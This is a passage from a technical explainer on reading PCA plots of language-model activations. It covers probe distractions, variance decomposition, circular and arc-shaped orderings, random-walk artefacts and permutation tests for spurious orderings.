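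PCA on these differences gives each review a score on PC1, and the sign of that score serves as a guess about the review's sentiment. With the ordinary prompts, this guess was highly accurate. Farquhar and colleagues then added one word to the end of both prompts in each pair, "Banana" for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the other half. Accuracy for sentiment fell to chance, 50%, while the sign of the PC1 score predicted the added word with high accuracy. The same thing happened with k-means, an algorithm that divides points into a chosen number of groups, here two.

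Their third method, contrast-consistent search, was supposed to be harder to distract. It trains a probe $p$ on each pair, with $x^+$ the positive prompt and $x^-$ the negative one, to make this loss small:

$$\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2 .$$

The first term pushes the two probabilities to sum to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second penalises answers near 50–50. Over 50 random starting points, the results split into two groups, and a substantial number of probes learned banana/shed with 100% accuracy. Farquhar and colleagues also proved that the loss cannot prevent this. For any yes/no property of the reviews, a probe that outputs 1 and 0 for a pair with the property, and 0 and 1 for a pair without it, has zero loss.

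The three-dimensional PCA plot explains the failure. The points formed prominent groups for banana and shed, and within those groups positive and negative reviews, marked by colour, were also separated, though less clearly. The activations therefore encoded both features. A method that looks for a single two-way split picks the larger one, and a reader who glances at the plot is likely to pick it too.

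Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that inserting "Banana" is artificial, so they repeated the experiment with a sentence giving a character called Alice a randomly positive or negative opinion of the review. PCA again grouped the points mainly by Alice's opinion, with subgroups for the review's sentiment, and the unsupervised methods predicted her opinion instead of the sentiment. In an instruction-tuned model, the opinion had to be repeated emphatically several times to produce an equally clear result. The strength of such a distraction thus varies by model, but format is more likely to have a strong effect than either insertion because it changes nearly every token.

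A plot cannot show whether the model's behaviour depends on a large component. Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* by removing components while the model ran. They gave multiple-choice questions to a LLaMA-2 chat model with 7 billion parameters, ran PCA on the last token's activations at layer 12, subtracted each activation's part along PC1 and let the model continue from there. The meaning stayed the same in 87% of the answers, but 62% changed their template, for instance by dropping an opening such as "Sure! Here is the response". Another 21% changed their phrasing in other ways, and 17% were identical to the originals.

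Removing the first three components instead made the model write out a rationale for each option and assess it. The same deletions at layers 6 and 20 left the final answers unchanged. So at one layer of this model, the first component mainly affected the form of the output. The format of the input was the same for all these questions. A cluster of equations on PC1 could reflect how the model will reply to equations or just the symbols on the page, and distinguishing the two requires an intervention.

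### Dividing the spread among the tags

The banana/shed plot shows one feature outweighing another, but only by eye and only in three dimensions. Researchers can put a number on each tag's contribution over all dimensions with an analysis of variance. If $h$ is the activation of a text with format $f$, law $l$ and complexity $c$, it can be written as

$$h = m + F_f + L_l + C_c + I_{flc} + \varepsilon .$$

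Here $m$ is the mean of all activations. The format effect $F_f$ is the centroid of format $f$ minus $m$, and the law and complexity effects are defined the same way for their tags. The interaction $I_{flc}$ is the mean of one combination, such as simple gas-law equations, minus $m$ and the three separate effects. The residual $\varepsilon$ is a text's activation minus the mean of its combination.

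When all combinations have the same number of texts, the sum over all texts of $|h-m|^2$ equals the sum of $|F_f|^2$ plus the sums for the other parts, so each part has a definite share of the total. In an unbalanced set, the shares overlap. For example, if every equation in the set is about springs and every program is about gases, no calculation can separate the effects of format and law.

Even a meaningless tag would get a small share, because the centroids of random groups differ a little. If a researcher assigned $k$ tags at random to $n$ texts, the average share would be $(k-1)/(n-1)$. For six laws and 720 texts, this is 5/719, or 0.7%, so a measured share of 1% for law would be mostly due to chance. Shuffling the tags many times gives the full range of shares to expect by chance.

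The other reference value concerns whether the model represents the laws in the same way in every format. Suppose that it represents them in four unrelated ways, using perpendicular directions for prose, equations, code and tables, each with equal strength. After we average over formats, a quarter of the variation connected with law remains in the law effect, and three quarters go to the interaction between law and format. A sizeable share for law is therefore weak evidence by itself that the formats share a representation. If they do share one, the interaction should be small.

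### Form and content from layer to layer

Programs are convenient for separating format from content because the same function can be written in many languages, and a computer can check whether two programs do the same thing. In *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026) had recent models such as Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6 produce 20 programs in each of ten languages, from Python to Haskell. At every layer, they measured how much of the variation in activations was explained by what the program computes and how much by the programming language. Language explained more in the early and late layers, while function explained more in the middle layers.

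The control was Pythia-6.9b, an older model with little training on code. It showed signs of the same rise and fall, but language dominated throughout. This helps address an objection to the main result, since a tag with more values gets a larger share by chance. With one activation for each of the 200 combinations, a random tag with 20 values would get 9.5% and one with ten values only 4.5%, which favours function over language. The same imbalance was present in the control, where language still had the larger share, so it cannot explain the difference between the two kinds of model. It may still exaggerate function's lead in the coding models.

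Christensen and colleagues also have evidence that the function representation is the same across languages. They took the average difference between two functions in other languages, added it to the stored state of a prompt in the target language, and hid the part of the prompt that named the function. The coding models then generally wrote the new function in the target language, but the control model did not. If each language represented functions in an unrelated way, adding a difference taken from other languages should not have had this effect.

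Ordinary sentences show a similar profile. In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) studied DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 671 billion parameters, and found the same qualitative results in two much smaller models. To separate a sentence's grammatical form from its meaning, they computed two kinds of centroid. The syntactic centroid averages the activations of sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech but unrelated meanings, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". The semantic centroid averages those of one sentence's translations into Arabic, Chinese, German, Italian, Spanish and Turkish.

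The similarity score for two sets of sentences measures how often nearest neighbours in one set have counterparts that are also neighbours in the other, from 0 (no relation) to 1 (the same nearest neighbours). With the last few token vectors joined end to end, sentences with matching grammar scored above 0.7 at every layer. English paraphrases scored low in the early layers and high in the central ones, and fell only at the last layer. Averaging the token vectors instead lowered the score for grammar and raised it for meaning, presumably because an average discards word order.

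Acevedo and colleagues then removed each sentence vector's component along one of its centroids and tested whether the remainder could be used to identify the sentence's grammatical template and to find its paraphrase among the three most similar candidates. For each task, they report the best score over all layers.

| Removed from the vector | Template identified | Paraphrase in top three |
|---|---|---|
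| Nothing | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Semantic centroid | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Syntactic centroid | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Removing the wrong sentence's centroid had little effect on either task. The two kinds of information are therefore largely separable, and removing the grammatical component even made it slightly easier to match meanings. The neighbour-based scores support this less clearly, since removing the syntactic centroid reduced the similarity between paraphrases in the central layers. Together, the two centroids accounted for at most about 40% of the vectors' squared length. This is not quite a share of variance, because the formula measures length from zero rather than from the mean of the data.

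The semantic centroid contained no English, but removing it still made English paraphrases much less similar, mainly in the central layers. So at least some directions that represent meaning in those layers are common to several languages. Acevedo and colleagues cite nine earlier studies with related findings about the deeper layers. These findings and the coding results make it plausible that a model's middle layers also represent the prose, equation and code versions of a law similarly. But neither study compared sentences with equations, LaTeX or tables. Tables may be a harder case, since they only imply the law.

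Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025) found evidence on the other side in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, which studied function vectors. Earlier researchers had proposed these vectors as a model's compact representation of a task. For example, a prompt might contain five pairs of opposites and ask for the opposite of a sixth word. The function vector is the sum of the outputs of certain attention heads, the parallel units that make up attention in each layer. Researchers choose these heads because copying their outputs into the model while it processes a scrambled prompt helps it answer correctly.

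Opiełka and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 models on two tasks, finding opposites and naming categories. They posed each task as open-ended questions in English and another language, and as multiple-choice questions. The function vectors for the open-ended questions clustered by task regardless of language. Those for the multiple-choice questions all clustered together, whichever task they posed, so the task representation did not carry over to that format.

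They then selected three heads by a different criterion, how well the similarities among their outputs matched the tasks. The resulting vectors clustered by task in all formats, although the average similarity within a task was 0.8 across languages and only 0.7 between open-ended and multiple-choice versions. The selection explains some of this clustering, since they picked the heads for grouping prompts by task. The method failed for the more abstract tasks "previous" and "next", where the vectors grouped by whether the items were words or letters, or by familiar lists such as the days of the week.

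These findings are compatible with those on code and grammar if different parts of a model keep different amounts of information about format. Multiple choice also changes more than a question's appearance, because the model has to output a letter that is already in the prompt instead of producing a word. Opiełka and colleagues found that the heads in function vectors were especially sensitive to this difference. A prose problem and a table problem that require the same kind of answer might well lie closer together.

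### Subtracting the format centroids

If format dominates the plot, a researcher can subtract each format's mean activation from the activations of texts in that format and run PCA again. All formats then have the same mean, and the new axes show the largest remaining variation. This removes only differences in means, so if code texts vary more widely than prose texts, they will still form a wider cloud around the same centre.

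A more serious problem is that interactions can remain and produce a plot that seems to show nothing. Here are four invented activations with two numbers each:

| Text | Activation | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Prose about a spring | (−5, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Prose about a gas | (−5, −2) | (0, −2) |
| Code about a spring | (5, −2) | (0, −2) |
| Code about a gas | (5, 2) | (0, 2) |

The prose centroid is (−5, 0) and the code centroid is (5, 0). After each format's centroid is subtracted, the prose about the spring coincides with the code about the gas. If the researcher colours the dots by law, both positions contain both colours, and the centroids of the two laws coincide. Format accounts for 86% of the original sum of squares, the interaction between format and law accounts for 14%, and law alone accounts for none. Within each format, the second coordinate still separates the laws perfectly,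 but its sign has the opposite meaning in code. Colouring the dots by both format and law would reveal this, as would running a separate PCA on each format.

Real interactions are usually less extreme, but Christensen and colleagues found a clear one. They computed the shift in activations that makes a model use iteration in Haskell and added it to a prompt for a Java program. The model wrote valid Java, but in a style closer to Haskell than the loop it wrote when asked directly for iteration in Java. The shift for iteration was therefore partly specific to Haskell.

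The banana/shed result probably involves an interaction as well. Both prompts in a pair ended in the same word, so any shift that the word added equally to both should have cancelled in the subtraction, apart from small differences due to scaling. PC1 of the differences still separated banana from shed, which suggests that the final word changed how the model encoded the label before it.

Averaging activations can also lose content. Christensen and colleagues invented an algorithm that sums a number's digits and then adds the digit count. They showed Gemma 4 31B a program for it in one language, transferred the resulting activations to a prompt without the program, and asked for a version in another language. The model wrote a correct program in 42 of 50 cases. When they instead transferred the mean of the activations from several languages, it wrote a plain digit sum all ten times, leaving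 out the unusual step of adding the digit count.

Subtracting the centroids also requires that each format covers the laws in the same proportions. Suppose that, along some direction, the spring shift is +1 and the gas shift is −1. If prose covers both equally and 90% of the code is about springs, the prose centroid contains no net shift, but the code centroid contains a shift of 0.8. After subtraction, code about springs lies at 0.2 and prose about springs at 1, so the subtraction has created a difference between the formats.

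Acevedo and colleagues describe a related problem. When they subtracted the vector of a Spanish translation from both an English sentence and its paraphrase, the two became much more similar, even in early layers where they had shared little. The similarity rose because both now contained the same subtracted vector, which no other pair shared. They therefore removed only the component along a centroid, which leaves a vector unchanged if it has no such component. Subtracting format centroids is safer in this respect, because the same vector is subtracted from every text in a format, so the distances within the format don't change.

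### The mix of texts

The axes also depend on how many texts of each kind the researcher includes. If a fraction $q$ of the texts are equations, the rest are prose, and the two centroids lie a distance $D$ apart, the variance due to format is $q(1-q)D^2$. Suppose $D$ is 10 and two equally common laws lie 6 apart in a perpendicular direction, so the variance due to law is 9. With equal numbers of equations and prose texts, the variance due to format is 25, and format dominates PC1. With 10% equations, it falls to 9, equal to the variance due to law. With 5%, it is 4.75, and law dominates PC1.

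When a set contains four formats, their proportions can determine which ones look alike in a plot. Consider a set of 720 texts with 288 prose texts, 288 equations, 72 code samples and 72 tables, where all four centroids are equally far apart. PC1 separates prose from equations because they are the two largest groups. PC2 separates these two from code and tables. The difference between code and tables appears only on PC3, so they overlap in a two-dimensional plot. A reader would probably conclude that the model represents code and tables similarly, although they are as far apart in the full space as any other pair. If code and tables were the common formats instead, prose and equations would overlap.

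Eran Elhaik made this objection to PCA in population genetics, where researchers plot people's genomes and draw conclusions from which populations lie close together. In a 2022 article in *Scientific Reports*, he tested PCA on colours, because the true relations among red, green, blue and black are known. The plots' arrangement changed considerably when he changed the number of samples per colour, and he concluded that PCA-based findings in population genetics are highly biased and need re-evaluation.

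One reply is that geneticists already knew about the effect. In 2009, Gil McVean explained how the positions on such a plot follow from the genetic relationships among the samples, and showed that uneven sampling distorts them. On this view, the distances on a PCA plot are predictable once the sample sizes are known, and the mistake is to interpret them without that information. The mathematical point is fair, but it helps only readers who learn each group's sample size and take it into account.

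The problem is easier to fix for language models than for genomes because researchers can usually write more texts. They can include equal numbers of texts for every combination of tags, or weight each text in inverse proportion to the size of its group when computing the mean and covariance matrix. If they must use an uneven collection, they can draw many balanced subsets and repeat the PCA on each. Formats that overlap in the full collection but separate in the balanced subsets overlapped because the group sizes were uneven.

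## Orderings: lines, arcs and circles

A plot coloured by a tag with a natural order, such as year, month or level of indentation, may show an ordering, in which the points or centroids lie along a line or curve in the tag's order. Formats have no natural order, so a plot coloured by format can show only groups.

Researchers use "ordering" for three claims that need different evidence: that the centroids are in order, that the individual texts are in order, and that the distances between centroids match the tag's scale. Suppose levels 1, 2 and 3 have centroids at 0, 1 and 2 on some axis, and the texts at each level have a standard deviation of 2 around their centroid. With 100 texts per level, the measured centroids will almost certainly be in order. But a random text from level 2 lies above a random text from level 1 only 64% of the time, so a plot of individual texts looks like one cloud.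 If the third centroid moves from 2 to 10, the centroids are still in order, but the distances between them no longer match the even spacing of the levels.

### Ordered centroids in three models

Bassi and Tomar, whose centroids for bracket depth appeared earlier, used the same method on three other tasks. They tagged tokens by indentation in Python code, by row and column in tables, and by the size of numbers (0 for numbers below 10, 1 for 10 to 99, and so on). For each tag they used 5,000 tokens from Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B and ran PCA on the centroids. They also trained probes on 4,000 of the tokens and tested them on the rest.

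| Tag | Values | Source texts | Components for 90% of centroid variance | Best probe score on unseen tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 0–10 | 3,000 | 1 | 53–57% correct |
| Table column | 0–8 | 2,000 | 1 | 98–99.6% correct |
| Table row | 0–14 | 2,000 | 1–4 | 75–82% correct |
| Indentation | 0–5 | 3,000 | 2–3 | 94–95% correct |
| Size of number | 0–8 | 5,000 | 4–5 | 54–69% of variance explained |

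The centroids for brackets lie in a nearly straight row, but the probe is weak. For indentation, the probe is right 94% of the time even though the centroids spread over two or three dimensions. The centroids for number size had no clear order on the plot, but a linear probe could partly predict the size of unseen numbers. So centroids can lie in a straight row without a good probe score, and a probe can score well without a straight row.

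Even the near-perfect line for brackets is weaker evidence of order than it looks. At layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B, the average activations for depths 2 to 10 pointed in nearly the same direction, while the average for depth 0 pointed in a different one. If ten averages coincide and an eleventh lies apart, PC1 explains 100% of their variance even though the ten have no order. Bassi and Tomar have other evidence of order from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. One of these directions became steadily more active with depth, while others were most active at a particular depth.

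Their plots also show PC1's share of the variance for indentation and table rows jumping to nearly 100% in the middle layers of Qwen3-4B, while it stayed at 45% to 65% in the Gemma models. They interpret this as a difference between architectures. The jump could also come from the very long first-token vectors described earlier. The first token of a program usually has indentation 0, so if the averages included first tokens, the centroid for level 0 would lie far from all the others.

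Bassi and Tomar list further limits. The bracket probe was at least 99% correct on its training tokens, so it had mostly learned which bracket characters went with which depth. Their synthetic texts closed every bracket with a round one, whatever the opening bracket was. Their proposed rule, that tags readable from the token itself give clean lines, is tentative because it is based on only four tasks.

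### Circles for days and months

Days of the week have an order but no first or last day, so a line would have to separate two neighbours. A circle keeps every day next to its neighbours. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) reports such circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B.

One way to find orderings is to group the directions in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary that point in similar ways, rebuild the activations from only one group at a time, and run PCA on the result. In layer 7 of GPT-2, one group gave a circle of weekdays and another a circle of months, both in calendar order. A third gave a curve of the years of the 20th century.

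An ordinary PCA plot of GPT-2's activations might not show these circles, because the grouping had already removed most other differences. Engels and colleagues also chose the axes on which the circle was clearest, usually PC2 and PC3. PC1 measured how strongly the group responded to a token, so the full shape was closer to a cone.

Trying several pairs of axes makes it more likely that one plot will show calendar order by chance. The seven days of the week can occur around a centre in 5,040 sequences, of which 14 are in calendar order if we allow any starting day and either direction, a probability of 1 in 360. For twelve months the probability is about 1 in 20 million, so trying a few pairs of axes cannot explain a complete circle of months.

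Engels and colleagues also ran PCA directly on activations from Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They used prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", covering every combination of 7 days and 7 durations, or 12 months and 12 durations. At many layers, the first two components of the activations at the day or month token formed a circle. PCA could find the circle without the autoencoder because little besides the day or month and the duration varied between prompts, which left few other sources of variance for PC1 to capture.

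Engels and colleagues then tested the circle on new texts. At layer 30 of Mistral 7B, they fitted the axes to plain weekday names and projected phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" onto them. The early versions shifted towards the previous day and the late ones towards the next. This is better evidence for a continuous order than the seven original points, because the new phrases were not used to fit the axes. A circle alone does not establish that a model computes with it, so they also edited the circles to test this. GPT-2, for example, had circles for both tags but solved only 8 of the 49 weekday problems.

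### Why word statistics produce circles

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derived such circles from how often words occur near each other. Their proofs concern word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector regardless of context. Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that words $i$ and $j$ occur together within a short window of text, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ their separate frequencies. The relevant matrix is

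$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac12 (P_{ij} + P_iP_j)} .$$

An entry of $M$ is zero if two words occur together as often as chance predicts, and positive if they occur together more often. Earlier work by several of the same researchers showed that common embedding methods learn the leading eigenvectors of $M$, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue, so we need these eigenvectors to predict the shape of the embeddings.

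For months, each entry $M_{ij}$ depends mainly on the time between months $i$ and $j$. January and March occur together about as much as June and August do, so $M_{ij} = C(d)$, where $d$ is the gap between the two months and $C$ is a function called the kernel. Each row of the matrix is then the row above it, shifted by one place.

We can check that a wave is an eigenvector of such a matrix. Give month $j$ a position $x_j$ on the circle and consider the vector with entries $\cos(kx_j)$, where $k$ fits a whole number of waves into the year. Seen from month $i$, a month at gap $d$ contributes $C(d)\cos(kx_i + kd)$, which equals $C(d)$ times $\cos(kx_i)\cos(kd) - \sin(kx_i)\sin(kd)$. The months at $+d$ and $-d$ have the same $C(d)$, so their sine terms cancel. This leaves

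$$\sum_j M_{ij}\cos(kx_j) = \Big[\sum_d C(d)\cos(kd)\Big]\cos(kx_i) .$$

The bracket is the same for every month, so it is the eigenvalue. The sine wave has the same eigenvalue, and therefore the same variance. If the cosine wave gives PC1 and the sine wave gives PC2, the months lie at $(\cos kx, \sin kx)$, which is a circle for one wave per year. Because the variances are equal, PCA may rotate the circle by any amount, and January can appear anywhere on it.

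The eigenvalues determine which waves get the top components. Karkada and colleagues found that the entries for months fall off roughly exponentially with the gap. If we scale the positions so that the year runs from −1 to 1, and let $s$ be the width of the kernel, then with many equally spaced items the $n$th wave has wavenumber and amplitude

$$k_n = \pi n, \qquad a_n = \sqrt{\frac{2s}{1 + s^2k_n^2}} .$$

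Each wave's variance is proportional to $a_n^2$. At $s = 1$, the once-a-year wave has $(1 + 4\pi^2)/(1 + \pi^2) \approx 3.7$ times the variance of the twice-a-year wave. The first sine–cosine pair holds about 59% of the total variance, so a two-dimensional plot shows a circle. The next pair bends the circle up and down twice as it goes around, which gives a three-dimensional plot the saddle shape of a Pringles crisp. Later pairs add smaller ripples.

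### Open sequences bend into arcs

The years from 1700 to 2020 have two ends, where items have neighbours on only one side. The sine terms no longer cancel there, so the waves that fit are slightly different. Karkada and colleagues also solved this case for an exponential kernel. The amplitude formula stays the same, but the values of $k_n$ are no longer multiples of $\pi$. At $s = 1$, their equations give $k_1 \approx 2.03$ for a sine wave on PC1 and $k_2 \approx 3.29$ for a cosine wave on PC2. PC1 and PC2 account for about 45% and 20% of the variance.

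A plot of PC1 against PC2 shows an arc whose ends curl inwards. PC1 rises through most of the sequence but turns back before the end, because $\sin(2.03x)$ peaks at $x = 0.77$. If the years from 1700 to 2020 had $s = 1$, PC1 would peak in 1984 and have the same value in 2020 as in 1948, though PC2 would separate these two years. A researcher who required strict order along PC1 would reject this sequence, even though it is perfectly ordered along the curve.

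The distances do not match the calendar either. In the full space, the squared distance between two items is proportional to $1 - e^{-d/s}$, which levels off as the gap $d$ grows. At $s = 1$, two items at opposite ends are only 2.2 times as far apart as two items separated by a tenth of the sequence.

### How well the prediction fits

Karkada and colleagues tested the theory on embeddings trained on 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 25,000. They estimated the kernel width from the word counts and predicted the curves. The predicted frequencies and relative sizes of the waves agreed well with the embeddings for months and years. The absolute sizes usually did not, because the simplest version of the theory assumes that $M$ has no negative eigenvalues and the real matrix has many.

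Departures from the predicted shape often have identifiable causes. The curve for years has kinks around the two world wars, which Wikipedia discusses unusually often. "May" is out of place because it is also a verb, so the axes for months were fitted without it.

Gemma 2 2B, prompted with short phrases, also produced a circle of months and an arc of years. When the prompt was only the word "May", the point for May stayed distorted through all the layers. When the prompt was "The month of the year is May", the distortion faded through the layers. The theory does not cover this use of context, so its success with Gemma is an empirical finding that does not follow from the proof.

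Other features of Gemma's plots come from how the model splits text into tokens. Each digit is a separate token, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 have similar activations. For US states, Karkada and colleagues left out the first component because it separated two-token names, such as New York, from the rest. The next components varied gradually across the map, as the theory predicts for places.

They also removed the direct evidence of the calendar from the word counts by setting the count for each pair of months to its chance value, which made every month–month entry of $M$ zero. They describe this as removing all sentences in which two months occur together. The months still formed a circle in the right order in embeddings with 1,000 dimensions.

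The order survives because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the reverse. Adding ten strongly seasonal words to the twelve months recovered the circle, while adding the number words from "one" to "seventeen" instead left the months in the wrong order. Because the calendar affects a large part of the matrix, changing the 144 month–month entries barely alters the leading eigenvectors.

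### The same arc from a random walk

A sequence can produce such an arc even when no calendar or other scale underlies it. In a random walk, each position is the previous one plus a random step. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what PCA does to a random walk. They wanted to understand plots of a network's weights during training, in which earlier researchers had found most of the variance on the first two components.

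In a space with many more dimensions than the walk has steps, random steps are almost perpendicular to one another. By Pythagoras, the squared distance between two positions is then proportional to the number of steps between them. It depends only on the gap, as it does for years, and the eigenvectors are again waves. For a walk of $n$ steps, the coordinate on component $k$ at step $t$ is proportional to $\cos(\pi kt/n)$, and the component's share of the variance is

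$$\frac{6}{\pi^2k^2} .$$

In PCA of a high-dimensional random walk, PC1 explains 61% of the variance, PC2 15% and PC3 7%. PC1 follows $\cos\theta$ and moves steadily from one end to the other, while PC2 follows $\cos 2\theta$ and goes out and back. Since $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$, the plot of PC2 against PC1 is a parabola. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions closely matched the predicted curves. The result holds for steps from any distribution that has zero mean and varies in enough dimensions.

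The open sequence of years gives the same curve when the kernel is very wide. Its wavenumbers then approach $n\pi/2$, so the variances fall as $1/n^2$ and the first three shares are again 61%, 15% and 7%. Neither a smooth arc nor a large PC1 share can therefore distinguish an encoded calendar from accumulated noise.

Random walks are relevant to language models because the residual stream is a running sum. Suppose each layer added a random vector of the same length. If we plotted one token's activations from all layers on common axes, PC1 would rise with depth and PC2 would reach its extreme in the middle layers. A reader might conclude that one property builds up through the model and another peaks halfway, even though the updates were random.

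Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also examined random walks with other rules. If every step includes the same push, PC1 follows the push and the later components look like those of an ordinary walk. If a force pulls the walk back towards a centre, the variance spreads more evenly over the components. The variances of the training path of ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, resembled those of a random walk with a constant push.

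### Horseshoes and phantom oscillations

Statisticians call the bent shape the arch or horseshoe effect. Neuroscientists see it when they apply PCA to the activity of many neurons over time. In a 2023 paper, *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis*, Shinn showed that smooth signals yield wave-shaped components even if nothing in the data oscillates. In a commentary on the paper, Dyer and Kording add that signals shifted in time have the same effect and that PCA on natural images has long been known to produce waves.

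*Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System* simulated six neurons with the same bell-shaped burst of activity at slightly different times. The first two components formed a horseshoe because the bursts were shifted copies of one another. If $f(t)$ is the burst, a copy delayed by a short time $\tau$ is approximately $f(t) - \tau f'(t)$. The copies therefore differ mainly by multiples of the slope $f'(t)$, and PCA finds components that look like the burst and its derivatives.

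Such smooth changes can also obscure the variable of interest. Kobak, Brendel and colleagues applied ordinary PCA to recordings from 832 neurons of monkeys comparing two vibrations (*Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data*, 2016). The resulting components were dominated by changes over time and mixed information about the vibration with information about the monkey's decision. Their alternative, demixed PCA, first splits the data into averages for each variable, much like the format and law effects in the previous section, and then looks for components of each part.

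### When an arc reflects a real order

PCA doesn't use the tags, so if separately written texts about different years fall in calendar order along an arc, the activations do vary with the year or with something that accompanies it. The horseshoe effect undermines interpretations of the bend, but not the order itself. PC2 separates the middle of the sequence from both ends, and PCA produces such a component for any smooth sequence. Claiming that PC2 represents a second concept, such as how typical or extreme a year is, therefore requires separate evidence.

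An arc reflects only how the data was sampled if the researcher built the similarity between neighbours into it. If a researcher cuts a long document into 100-token windows, starting a new one every 10 tokens, and plots the mean activation of each, neighbouring windows share 90 tokens, so their means must be close. The plot would show a smooth curve ordered by position even if the document's tokens were in random order. The same applies to successive layers, successive stages of training and texts that each add a sentence to the previous one.

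New data can separate these cases. If the arc for years reflects how the model represents years, a second set of texts with different wording should follow the same order on the axes fitted to the first set. Two independent random walks would each form an arc on their own axes, but in 10,000 dimensions the top two axes of one walk would capture only about 0.02% of the variance of the other. The test with "very early on Monday" passed a check of this kind. Such a check cannot rule out that the order comes from a property that accompanies the tag in both sets, such as a spelling pattern, so the second set should vary such properties too.

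### How often chance puts levels in order

Arcs are relevant to long sequences, but many plots have only three to five levels, which can easily fall in order by chance. Three centroids can occur in six orders along an axis. Two of these count as correct, one rising and one falling, because the sign of a component is arbitrary, so the probability of a correct order by chance is 1/3. If a researcher looks at three axes and treats them as independent, the probability that the levels are in order on at least one is $1 - (2/3)^3$, or 70%.

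| Levels | Chance on one axis | Chance on at least one of three independent axes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/3 | 70% |
| 4 | 1/12 | 23% |
| 5 | 1/60 | 5% |
| 6 | 1/360 | 0.8% |

The assumption of independence fails if the researcher fits the axes to the centroids themselves. The coordinates on different components are then uncorrelated, but two sequences that both rise steadily, or both fall, always have a positive correlation, so at most one component can put the levels in strict order. Three centroids have only two components, and the chance that one of them puts the centroids in order is 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3, or about 67%.

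A chance ordering on any one axis is much less likely with five levels, but repeating the plot at every layer gives chance more opportunities. A model with 32 layers and three axes per layer has 96 axes to check, so the expected number of chance orderings is 96/60, or 1.6. If the axes were independent, the probability of at least one would be 80%. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so chance orderings tend to come in runs, which lowers the probability of seeing any but leaves the expected number at 1.6. An ordering that appears in layers 14 to 17 may therefore be a single coincidence and shouldn't count as four confirmations.

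### Permutation tests

A permutation test measures how often chance would produce a pattern as strong as the observed one. The researcher chooses a score in advance, such as the strongest rank correlation between tag and position over all 96 combinations of layer and axis. They then shuffle the tags, recompute the score and repeat this perhaps 1,000 times. If $b$ of the $m$ shuffled scores equal or exceed the real one, the p-value is $(b+1)/(m+1)$. Each shuffled data set must go through the same search as the real one. Otherwise the p-value does not account for the 95 combinations that the researcher tried but did not report.

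Shuffling tags among individual texts tests whether the tag has any relation to the activations, which is too easy a test for an ordering. If five levels form tight clusters for reasons unrelated to their order, and the clusters happen to lie in order, the real correlation will be far above any shuffled one. That result correctly shows that the levels differ, but their order could still be a coincidence.

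The researcher tests the order by shuffling the names of the levels while keeping each group of texts together. Five levels have 60 possible orders if an order and its reverse count as one, so even a perfect result on one axis chosen in advance cannot have a p-value below 1/60, or about 0.017. For three levels, the minimum is 1/3. Only adding more levels, not more texts, can lower the minimum.

In a search over 96 looks, each look shows the centroids in one of the 60 arrangements, and exactly one of the 60 possible renamings of the levels turns it into a perfect ordering. If the 96 looks contain 20 different arrangements, then 20 of the 60 renamings produce a perfect ordering somewhere, and the p-value for finding one is 20/60, or 0.33. This method also accounts for the similarity between neighbouring layers, which tend to repeat the same arrangement, because it counts each arrangement only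 once.

Sequences of document windows or layers need a different test, because shuffling destroys their smoothness. Almost any smooth sequence, even a random walk, would look more ordered than its shuffled versions. A fair comparison keeps the smoothness and removes only the pattern being tested. *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching* did this for rotating patterns in neural activity by comparing the recordings with permuted data that had matching covariance. For a path through a model's layers, simulated random walks of the same length are a reasonable equivalent.

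### Fitting competing shapes

A permutation test can show that an order is unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't show whether the shape is a line, an arc or a circle. In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026) compare candidate shapes as models of the data. For each shape, they compute how far apart the texts should be, given their tags, and then look for a linear projection of the activations that reproduces these distances.

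Their candidates predict quite different distances for three dates in the same year:

| Shape | 1 January to 1 July | 1 July to 31 December | 1 January to 31 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Semicircle | 1.41 | 1.41 | 2 |
| Circle | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Separate clusters | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Let $x_i$ be the activation of text $i$, $W$ the fitted projection and $d_{ij}$ the distance that the shape predicts. The fit is scored by its stress on texts left out of the fitting:

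$$S = \frac{\sum_{i<j}\big(\lVert Wx_i - Wx_j\rVert - d_{ij}\big)^2}{\sum_{i<j} d_{ij}^2} .$$

A stress of zero is a perfect fit. Like a probe, the method has to be tested on texts left out of the fitting. Unlike PCA, it uses the tags, so it can find a circle in directions with little variance. A low stress therefore shows that the activations contain such a shape, but not whether it is one of their largest features.

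Tiblias and colleagues gave Qwen, Llama and Gemma models short stories about three people, with a date or time for each, followed by an unfinished sentence such as "The first person that took a bus was". They then fitted seven shapes to the activations at every layer. A circle fitted best for calendar dates, but separate clusters fitted best when the unfinished sentence was about who was born in a particular season. The stories were the same in both versions, and the causal mask prevents a date's activation from depending on later text, so this change must arise at tokens after the date.

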